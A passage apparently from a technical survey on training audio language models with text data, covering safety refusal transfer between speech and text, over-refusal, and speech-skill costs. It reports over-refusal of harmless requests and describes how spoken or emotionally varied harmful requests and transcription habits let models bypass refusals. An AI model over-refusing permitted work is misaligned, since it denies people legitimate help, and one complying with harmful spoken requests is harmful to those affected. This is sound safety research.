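Comparisons of the same models on written and spoken requests have mixed results. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three generations of Qwen audio models. When a harmful recording came with a written prompt, the oldest model, Qwen-Audio, gave harmful answers 57% of the time, compared with 19% for written requests. The rates were 28% and 11% for Qwen2-Audio, and 10% and 13% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

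Refusals learned from text may carry over to speech more easily in newer models, but developers may also have trained these models on spoken safety data. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

Both models that accept speech alone gave fewer harmful answers to it than to text. For Qwen2-Audio, JSR was 6% with speech alone and 28% when a written prompt accompanied the recording. Requests that combine speech and writing may therefore need their own safety examples. But the figure for speech alone may be low partly because the model misunderstood some recordings rather than refusing the requests.

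A frozen backbone would allow a cleaner test because speech training does not change how it responds to text. If it refuses a written request but answers the spoken version, the difference must come from the form in which the speech reaches the backbone. Researchers would need to check that the model understood the recording, since the frozen version of VoiceTextBlender often seems to have transcribed questions instead of answering them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes a way to do this, scoring safety only for answers that show correct understanding. It also distinguishes refusals from other harmless answers.

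Speech also carries information that a transcript leaves out. The test set in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) has 520 harmful requests, each spoken in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three levels of intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. A model can't learn from a written safety example that a request deserves the same refusal whether the speaker sounds frightened or calm.

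The format of the response may matter more than the similarity between speech and text. Hsiao and colleagues' model transcribes a spoken question before answering it, and so did Audex in its safety test. Such a model has the request in writing before it answers, so refusals learned from text are more likely to carry over. The match with text safety data is imperfect, because the transcript appears in the model's output rather than the user's turn and may contain mistakes.

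### Whether speech examples undo the protection

If a training mixture consists of written refusals, harmless spoken questions with answers, and recordings with transcripts, a model could fit all of it by refusing harmful requests only when they are written and complying with every spoken request. Training would not penalise this behaviour, because no example pairs a harmful spoken request with a refusal. Only the weights and representations that speech shares with text would make it less likely.

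Training on transcription may especially weaken refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training relies heavily on the opening words of an answer. Even a model with no safety training tends to continue safely if its answer begins with a refusal phrase. Transcription trains the model to begin with the speaker's first words. If a user asks aloud how to break into a car, a model with a strong transcription habit may start by repeating the question, and its answer would then lack the opening that usually leads to a refusal. A clear written instruction to transcribe might limit this habit to transcription tasks.

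Training on harmless speech can weaken a model's safety. In experiments by Roh and colleagues, which included no safety examples, training on harmless recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful requests raised one model's JSR to 87%. No published study seems to have trained the same speech model with and without text safety data and then compared the two versions on harmful spoken requests.

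Such a study could train four copies of one model on the same speech, giving one no safety examples, one written examples, one recordings of those same examples, and one half of each. The last three would need the same total number of safety examples. If the copy with written examples refused written requests but answered spoken ones, testing the same backbone before its weights changed would help show why. If this frozen version refused the spoken requests, that would suggest that later speech training had undone the protection, whereas if it answered them, the written refusals had probably never carried over to speech.

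Lee and colleagues propose merging the weights of a safety-tuned model with those of a model that is good at images, to avoid the conflict between the two kinds of training. This is an alternative to replay, but its value for speech is unknown.

### Voiced safety data

Developers can synthesise speech from written safety examples, so they don't have to assume that refusals carry over from text. Yang, Qu and colleagues did this with questions from BeaverTails and trained LoRA matrices in all three Qwen models. They paired each recording with a written prompt such as "Answer the question in the audio."

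One method, ordinary SFT, used 1,400 recorded questions with full answers from the safe part of BeaverTails. Another, first-token training, used 700 harmful questions and 700 harmless ones made by changing a few words, such as asking how to teach a dog to befriend cats instead of killing them. It trained the model on only the first token of each answer, which was "I" for harmful questions, as in "I'm sorry", and the original model's usual first token for harmless ones.

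The researchers' own method used the same pairs but trained the model's internal state h just before the first token:

harmful question: h → h₀ + v

harmless question: h → h₀ − v

Here h₀ is the original model's state, and v is a direction that makes the model more likely to begin with "I". Penalizing changes to the weights limited forgetting. All figures in the table are percentages, and the columns for spoken and written requests give JSR.

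| Model and training | Speech with a written prompt | Text only | Speech only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, original | 56.7 | 19.5 | – | 1.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.9 | 36.3 | – | 0.4 |
| First token | 7.6 | 3.8 | – | 7.8 |
| Internal state | 7.5 | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 19.7 | 36.1 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| First token | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
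| Internal state | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.0 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 34.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| First token | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Internal state | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Ordinary SFT on the voiced examples made all three models less safe with written requests. The cause is more likely to be the full answers or the mix of questions than the recordings, because the other two methods also used recordings and reduced JSR in every condition. The examples also came from BeaverTails, which made Zhang and colleagues' text models less safe too.

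First-token training lowered JSR on written requests by at least 80% in each model, although every harmful question in the training data was a recording. Safety training on speech can therefore protect text, which gives some support to the idea that speech and text share a refusal mechanism. But it doesn't show that written examples would protect speech equally well. In Lee and colleagues' preference experiment, text pairs barely helped with images, even though image pairs helped with written requests.

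Most developers don't have to rely on written examples alone, because training on spoken ones takes little compute. Training on 1,400 recordings took about 35 minutes on two GPUs. Making the recordings varied is harder, since synthetic American voices cover only some of the ways people speak. Written examples are still useful for long requests, system prompts and anything else that is awkward to read aloud.

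### Refusing too much

Safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Wang, Guan and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples, leaving a dataset that was about two thirds refusals. The model answered 52% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 92% before safety training. When the ordinary examples were included, it answered 77%.

Dao and colleagues' limit of 0.5% for Ichigo applied to examples of unintelligible audio, so it is no guide to the right share of refusals of harmful requests. They made these examples by putting speech tokens in random order and having another model write suitable replies. In their demonstration, Ichigo asks the user to repeat the question. Learning from such examples requires a model to distinguish speech from noise, which is a different task from judging whether a clear sentence asks for something harmful.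 Ichigo's training does show, however, that even a very narrow kind of refusal can spread to ordinary requests.

Training on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones reduces refusals of harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares text models trained only on harmful prompts with models also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the harmless prompts lowered refusals of harmless requests written in that style from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless requests from about a third to about 15%. However, it also raised the jailbreak success rate on one test, from 2.1% to 5.1% when the model was trained on the hardest harmful prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% when it was trained on randomly chosen ones.

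Closely matched harmless questions reduced over-refusal in speech too. When Yang, Qu and colleagues replaced them with random ones in first-token training, over-refusal rose from 7.8% to 18.1% in Qwen-Audio, from 10.1% to 16.6% in Qwen2-Audio and from 6.2% to 8.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni. *SARSteer* (2025) uses similar pairs for testing, because existing sets of harmless spoken questions often fail to reveal over-refusal in borderline cases.

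Over-refusal can also spread from one kind of input to another. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on image preference pairs raised the refusal rate for harmless written questions from 14% to 42%.

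## What replay costs in speech skill

Every text example in a training mixture uses training time that could have gone to speech. So far, including a modest share of text seems to reduce transcription and translation performance only slightly. When speech skill does fall, the reason is harder to identify because few experiments separate the possible causes, and hardly any test the skills that depend on how something sounds.

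### Lost exposure, interference and extra computing

If the training budget is fixed, replaying text data means the model sees fewer speech examples. A developer can keep all the speech examples by using more computing, but the text updates may still interfere with what the model learns from them.

If a run has T draws and a share r of them are text, speech gets (1 − r)T draws. To give speech T draws while keeping the same share of text, the developer has to lengthen the run to T / (1 − r) draws.

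| Text share of draws | Speech draws left in a fixed budget | Extra draws that keep speech constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 15% | 85% | 18% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 300% |

Replay adds few draws at the text shares used in most fine-tuning recipes, but many at those used in pre-training. The added computing isn't quite proportional to the added draws, because a text draw may be longer or shorter than a speech draw. With the invented conversation lengths used earlier for VoiceTextBlender, 18% more draws would add 27% more tokens if the conversations were long and 8% more if they were short. In the actual training, text accounted for roughly 190 of the 1,280 GPU-hours if every draw took about the same time.

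Separating lost exposure from interference takes three runs. Let A be the WER after T draws of speech alone, B the WER after T draws of the mixture, and C the WER after a longer run with T draws of speech plus the text. Then

B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

where C − A measures interference and B − C measures lost exposure. Suppose that A is 6.0, B is 6.4 and C is 6.1. A developer who had only the first two figures might cut the text share, although longer training would remove three quarters of the loss. C − A can also be negative, because text practice sometimes helps with speech, as it apparently did when replay raised Hsiao and colleagues' accuracy on spoken questions.

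Most published comparisons report only B − A. If both versions of VoiceTextBlender ran for the full 100,000 steps, the joint model drew about 15% fewer speech samples than the speech-only model. Its English WER was still only 0.07 higher, so the combined loss in English speech recognition was close to zero.

### Two sweeps from pre-training

The most detailed tests of how much text to include in the training data come from pre-training, where the model starts with random weights and has no text ability to preserve. These tests show how text and speech compete during training, but they can't determine the right ratio of text to speech for fine-tuning a language model that is already trained.

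*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* describes SODA, a family of models that predict text and audio tokens in one sequence. To choose a mixture, its developers trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, taking between 0% and 50% of the tokens from web text and the rest from YouTube speech with transcripts. Audio loss stayed level up to 5% text and rose beyond that, and transcription and speech synthesis also got worse beyond 5%. Text loss fell sharply between 0% and 2.5% and kept falling as the share grew. The developers therefore chose 5% text, though they suggest a higher share for anyone who cares more about knowledge and reasoning.

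The total was fixed, so a model with 50% text saw half as much speech. The same study fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens:

L = 3.169 + 215,886 / N^0.684 + 4,750 / D^0.439

For 150 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 3.91. Removing 5% of the tokens raises it by 0.004, which would hardly show on a graph, and removing half raises it by 0.07. The flat stretch up to 5% text is therefore what we would expect if text only replaced a little speech. At higher shares of text, a rise well above the formula's prediction would point to interference. The formula is only a rough guide, since it comes from models that all had 5% text and it counts the loss on transcripts as well as audio. A better test would give every model 10 billion tokens of speech and add the text on top.

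Lu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer*, tested much higher text shares. Their model groups neighbouring speech tokens into patches, so speech takes up less of the sequence. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions for 200,000 steps, with text making up 75%, 67% or 50% of the tokens (speech-to-text ratios of 1:3, 1:2 and 1:1). They evaluated these versions on written and spoken HellaSwag.

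Moving from 1:3 to 1:2 raised spoken accuracy from 40.2% to 41.3%. Moving on to 1:1 left it level at 41.2%, while written accuracy fell from 49.7% to 47.2%. A baseline without patches behaved the same way: between 1:2 and 1:1, its spoken accuracy went from 36.8% to 37.0% and its written accuracy from 47.1% to 45.4%. When the researchers repeated their main experiments three times, the patched model's scores varied by a standard deviation of only 0.13 points for speech and 0.06 for text. If the variation is similar at other ratios, the patched model's loss in text is real and its change in speech between 1:2 and 1:1 is noise. (Two tables in the paper give 49.2% for what seems to be the same model at 1:2, which would make the loss in text 2.0 points rather than 2.5.)

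In SODA, any text share above 5% harmed audio prediction, whereas Lu, Gaur and colleagues could raise the share from 50% to 67% without any loss in speech. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the ranges tested overlap only at 50% and neither study compares 5% with 67%. At the top of Lu, Gaur and colleagues' range, 75% text gave lower spoken accuracy than 67%.

The studies also measured different skills. SODA's audio loss measures how well a model predicts the exact sound of a recording, at 100 tokens per second, and a model can't learn this from web text. Choosing the end of a spoken story depends partly on common sense, which a model can learn from text. More text can therefore make up for less speech on HellaSwag, but not for audio prediction.

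The supply of speech also differed. SODA's developers had about 131 billion tokens from YouTube for training runs of 10 billion, so each speech token that text displaced was probably new to the model. Lu, Gaur and colleagues say they had already reused their speech data about six times. A larger share of speech would mostly have added more repeats, and a model learns less from those than from new recordings. This may explain why spoken accuracy in their tests stopped rising at a ratio of 1:2.

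Neither sweep started from a trained text model, but SODA's developers tried that separately. They trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the 5% mixture, one from random weights and one from a Qwen3 text model. The Qwen3 version finished with more text knowledge, scoring 47.1% on HellaSwag against 44.5%, but its WER was worse, at 17.3% against 7.0%. Its training was also less stable, and the developers had enough compute for only one run of each, so different settings might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that some of the loss in speech skill may come from starting with a text model rather than from replaying text.

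*BuzzASR* (2026) describes more than 100 speech recognisers, each for a single language, fine-tuned on text-only and transcription batches. Results improved as the share of transcription rose from 10% to 20% to 50%, the highest share tested. Training on five times as many lines of text brought little or no improvement. Replay recipes for fine-tuning rarely use as much as 50% text, so these results are mainly a reason not to go far above that share.

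### Whether text updates loosen the link with speech

In encoder-adapter models, text replay could interfere with what the backbone has learned from speech. The adapter's vectors resemble text embeddings but don't match them exactly, and speech training teaches the backbone to process them. A text-only update changes the backbone using only actual text embeddings, so its loss doesn't measure whether the backbone can still process the adapter's output.

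In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through a small projector and trained the system to transcribe recordings about banking, insurance and healthcare. They then adapted it to a larger set of banking recordings and to lectures on agriculture and musical instruments. During adaptation they froze the encoder and projector and trained only LoRA matrices, so any weakening of the link had to come from changes inside the language model.

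The text examples were transcripts with random spelling errors, which the model had to correct. Half of each mixed batch came from the new subject, as corrupted transcripts and sometimes recordings. The other half came from the original training data, as recordings, corrupted transcripts, and text made by replacing each projected speech vector with its nearest word pieces.

On banking, WER was 8.0% before adaptation, 6.38% after adaptation with text from the new data, and 4.55% after adaptation with all the new recordings. Text updates therefore improved the model's transcripts, though by less than recordings did. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.83 points to a modality gap, meaning that the language model had not been trained on the projector's noisy output. That may explain part of the difference, but recordings, unlike transcripts, also teach a model how the new speakers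 sound.

Another of their results is better evidence that the link can weaken. They varied the share of each batch that came from the new banking text. WER was lowest at about 50% and rose again above that, as the share of original training material shrank. The researchers suggest partial forgetting as one cause. It isn't clear whether this part of the experiment left out all recordings or only the new ones, so it's hard to say what had been maintaining the link.

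When 10% of the adaptation examples had recordings (3 hours 37 minutes for banking and 50 minutes for musical instruments), mixed batches did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all the recordings, or better. They also beat training on the same few recordings without text. That comparison keeps the amount of new speech the same, so it comes close to measuring C − A, and it shows that adding text improved speech skill. With all the recordings available, the advantage mostly disappeared. Mixed batches reached 4.19% against 4.55% for ordinary fine-tuning on banking, but 16.97% against 15.97% on musical instruments.

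*Exploring Fine-Tuning of Large Audio Language Models for Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) found a similar result in a different task, understanding spoken requests. Training on text alone reached about 85% to 95% of the best score. Adding recordings for 2% to 5% of the data raised this to 97% on one test set and 94% on the others. With this little speech, training on text first and adding speech later generally worked better than mixing the two from the start.

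Both studies used text that served the speech task. A replayed chat about holiday plans won't teach a model banking vocabulary, so developers shouldn't expect replay to improve transcription in the same way. The risk to the link is probably small in replay, however, because most of the mixture is speech, which keeps correcting the backbone. The risk should be greater in stages that contain no speech, such as text-only reinforcement learning at the end of a recipe.

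In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on written reasoning problems, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The model takes text, audio, images and video. Its average on nine scores for reasoning about video with sound rose from 39.80 to 49.39, but its perception got worse. A short final stage of reinforcement learning on audio and video brought perception back above its original level and kept 93.5% of the reasoning gain. This stage used about 90% fewer input tokens than its full audio-visual version.

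After text-only SFT, accuracy on Daily-Omni, one of the reasoning tests, fell from 62.07% to 52.72%. SFT on audio and video also lowered it, to 54.64%, so most of the fall seems to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the missing audio.

The two text-only stages also took less compute, at 284 GPU-hours against 655 for the same stages with audio and video. The saving came from shorter inputs, which totaled 0.505 billion tokens instead of 1.306 billion, and not from less compute per token.

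### A comparison from vision

The experiment closest to a pure test of interference kept all the multimodal data and added text to it, though it used images rather than speech. In *GenieBlue*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a phone model that could handle images without becoming worse at ordinary language tasks. They trained BlueLM-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on 7 million fine-tuning examples, then repeated the training with 2 million more text-only examples of general questions, code and mathematics.

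| Score | Before image training | 7 million examples | With 2 million more text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueLM, mean of seven image tests | – | 66.19 | 66.19 |
| Qwen2.5, mean of seven image tests | – | 65.01 | 64.71 |
| BlueLM, mean of seven text tests | 60.16 | 43.78 | 47.03 |
| BlueLM, MMLU | 74.13 | 57.50 | 57.67 |
| BlueLM, GSM8K | 86.13 | 66.11 | 69.90 |
| BlueLM, harder mathematics (MATH) | 38.94 | 19.26 | 30.60 |
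| BlueLM, conversation (MT-Bench rating) | 5.42 | 3.92 | 3.92 |

The extra text barely changed the average image score, but scores on individual tests moved more, in both directions. For example, BlueLM lost 4.3 points on questions about real-world photographs and gained 2.3 on questions about text in pictures. The loss might matter to a developer who particularly needs a model to answer questions about photographs.

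Adding text helped much less than it did in VoiceTextBlender. It recovered only a fifth of BlueLM's average loss on text tests, mostly in mathematics, and nothing in conversation. One reason may be that the 7 million examples already included about 1.5 million without images. The experiment therefore raised the share of text from about 21% to 39%, and the first 21% may already have prevented most of the loss. The added data also came from public collections rather than the backbone's own answers. Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude that more text is not enough, and they freeze the original model instead.

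The extra text increased the number of fine-tuning examples by 29%. In this case, the main drawback was the extra computing, and there was little interference on average. Speech may behave differently because transcription makes the model write text in a narrow form, while many image tasks involve ordinary answers.

### Claims of parity in large systems

Several developers of large systems say their models handle audio without losing text ability. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* says its model is on par with its text-only counterparts on text, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the same of the larger Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Kong and colleagues dispute the claim for Qwen3-Omni. The table pairs each text model with its audio-capable counterpart and adds Audex for comparison. The Qwen3-Omni figures are for the reasoning version and come from Kong and colleagues, who measured some of them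 themselves.

| Text test (%) | Qwen3 → Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Plus → Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Nemotron-Cascade-2 → Audex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 → 88.8 | 94.3 → 94.2 | 86.3 → 86.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9 → 80.4 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 79.8 → 78.9 |
| GPQA | 73.4 → 73.1 | 85.9 → 83.9 | 76.1 → 74.9 |
| IFBench | 62.2 → 52.4 | 51.1 → 52.6 | 82.9 → 77.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 66.0 → 59.2 | 67.1 → 65.6 | 87.2 → 85.3 |
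| Olympiad mathematics (IMO AnswerBench) | 65.7 → 59.9 | 68.3 → 65.5 | 79.3 → 81.1 |
| Reasoning over long texts (AA-LCR) | 51.8 → 11.0 | 62.0 → 57.0 | 39.1 → 39.3 |

Qwen3-Omni's knowledge scores are "on par" with its counterpart's, but its programming, mathematics and instruction-following scores are not. Its sharp drop on long texts may be partly due to its shorter context window, which holds 64,000 tokens against its counterpart's 256,000. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus comes much closer to its counterpart. It scores lower on ten of the 12 text tests in its report, and its average across all 12 is 1.2 points lower. Its instruction following is slightly better, which its developers attribute to later training stages.

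These comparisons show how much text ability a model lost while learning audio, but not how much better at audio it would have been with less text. A developer needs to know both to choose the share of text in the training data. Measuring the second would require training another version on the same audio with little or no text, which is expensive at this scale and would produce a model nobody wants to release.

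Comparing audio scores between systems is a poor way to measure how replay affects speech skill. Text made up about two thirds of Audex's training tokens. Audex transcribes a collection of English test sets better than Qwen3-Omni, with a word error rate of 6.82 against 8.00, but it does worse on MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding, with 63.4% against 70.2%. The two systems have different backbones, encoders and audio data, any of which could matter more than the share of text.

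Those other effects can be large even when the text share is fixed. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* kept 60% text throughout and changed only how the training data alternated between speech and text. Shortening the chunks from an average of 19 seconds to 5 raised accuracy on spoken questions from 37.6% to 40.7% without lowering text scores. Lu, Gaur and colleagues' patches added 4.5 points to spoken HellaSwag at the same ratio, about four times as much as moving from 75% to 67% text. A team disappointed with its model's speech skill may gain more by improving how it prepares the speech than by cutting the text.

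### Skills that the tests leave out

Most of these results concern skills in which the words matter more than the voice. A model can transcribe, translate, answer questions about a recording or complete spoken HellaSwag without detecting whether the speaker is angry. Hsiao and colleagues scored spoken answers from transcripts, so a flat or unpleasant voice did not lower the score as long as the words were clear.

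Replaying text can support the speech skills that depend on words, because they share vocabulary, facts and reasoning with written language. It is much less useful for recognising emotion, age or accent, speaking naturally, or knowing when to interrupt, because written conversations contain no tone of voice or pauses. If text displaces speech examples, these non-verbal skills could therefore get worse while word error rate stays level. This prediction is based on how the training works, and the published comparisons are too limited to confirm or refute it.

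The SODA sweep comes closest to testing whether replay weakens speech skill. It includes Salmon, which checks whether a model assigns a lower probability to a recording when the speaker, background noise or room changes partway through. Scores barely moved as the text share rose, and SODA's developers conclude that this skill is robust to added text. But Salmon scores barely moved with anything else in their experiments either. Their finished models scored 70.0% with 135 million parameters and 70.4% with 4 billion. If the test can't separate models of such different sizes, it is unlikely to reveal a modest loss from replay. Their test of grammar in speech has a similar problem, because small models score close to the 50% expected from guessing.

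VoiceTextBlender's AIR-Bench rating, which partly reflects how well the model recognizes emotion and speaker identity, was no lower when training included text data than when it didn't. This is only slight evidence that replay doesn't harm those skills, because a single rating across many kinds of question could hide a loss in any one of them. The model can't produce speech, so the result doesn't show whether replay affects speech quality.

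Developers can fill much of this gap with existing tests for speech systems. They could score emotion and speaker questions separately, ask listeners to rate generated speech, and measure how closely it matches a target voice. For models that listen and speak at the same time, they could measure how quickly the model replies and how often it talks over the user. Running these tests on versions A, B and C would show whether to address a loss with longer training or with less text.
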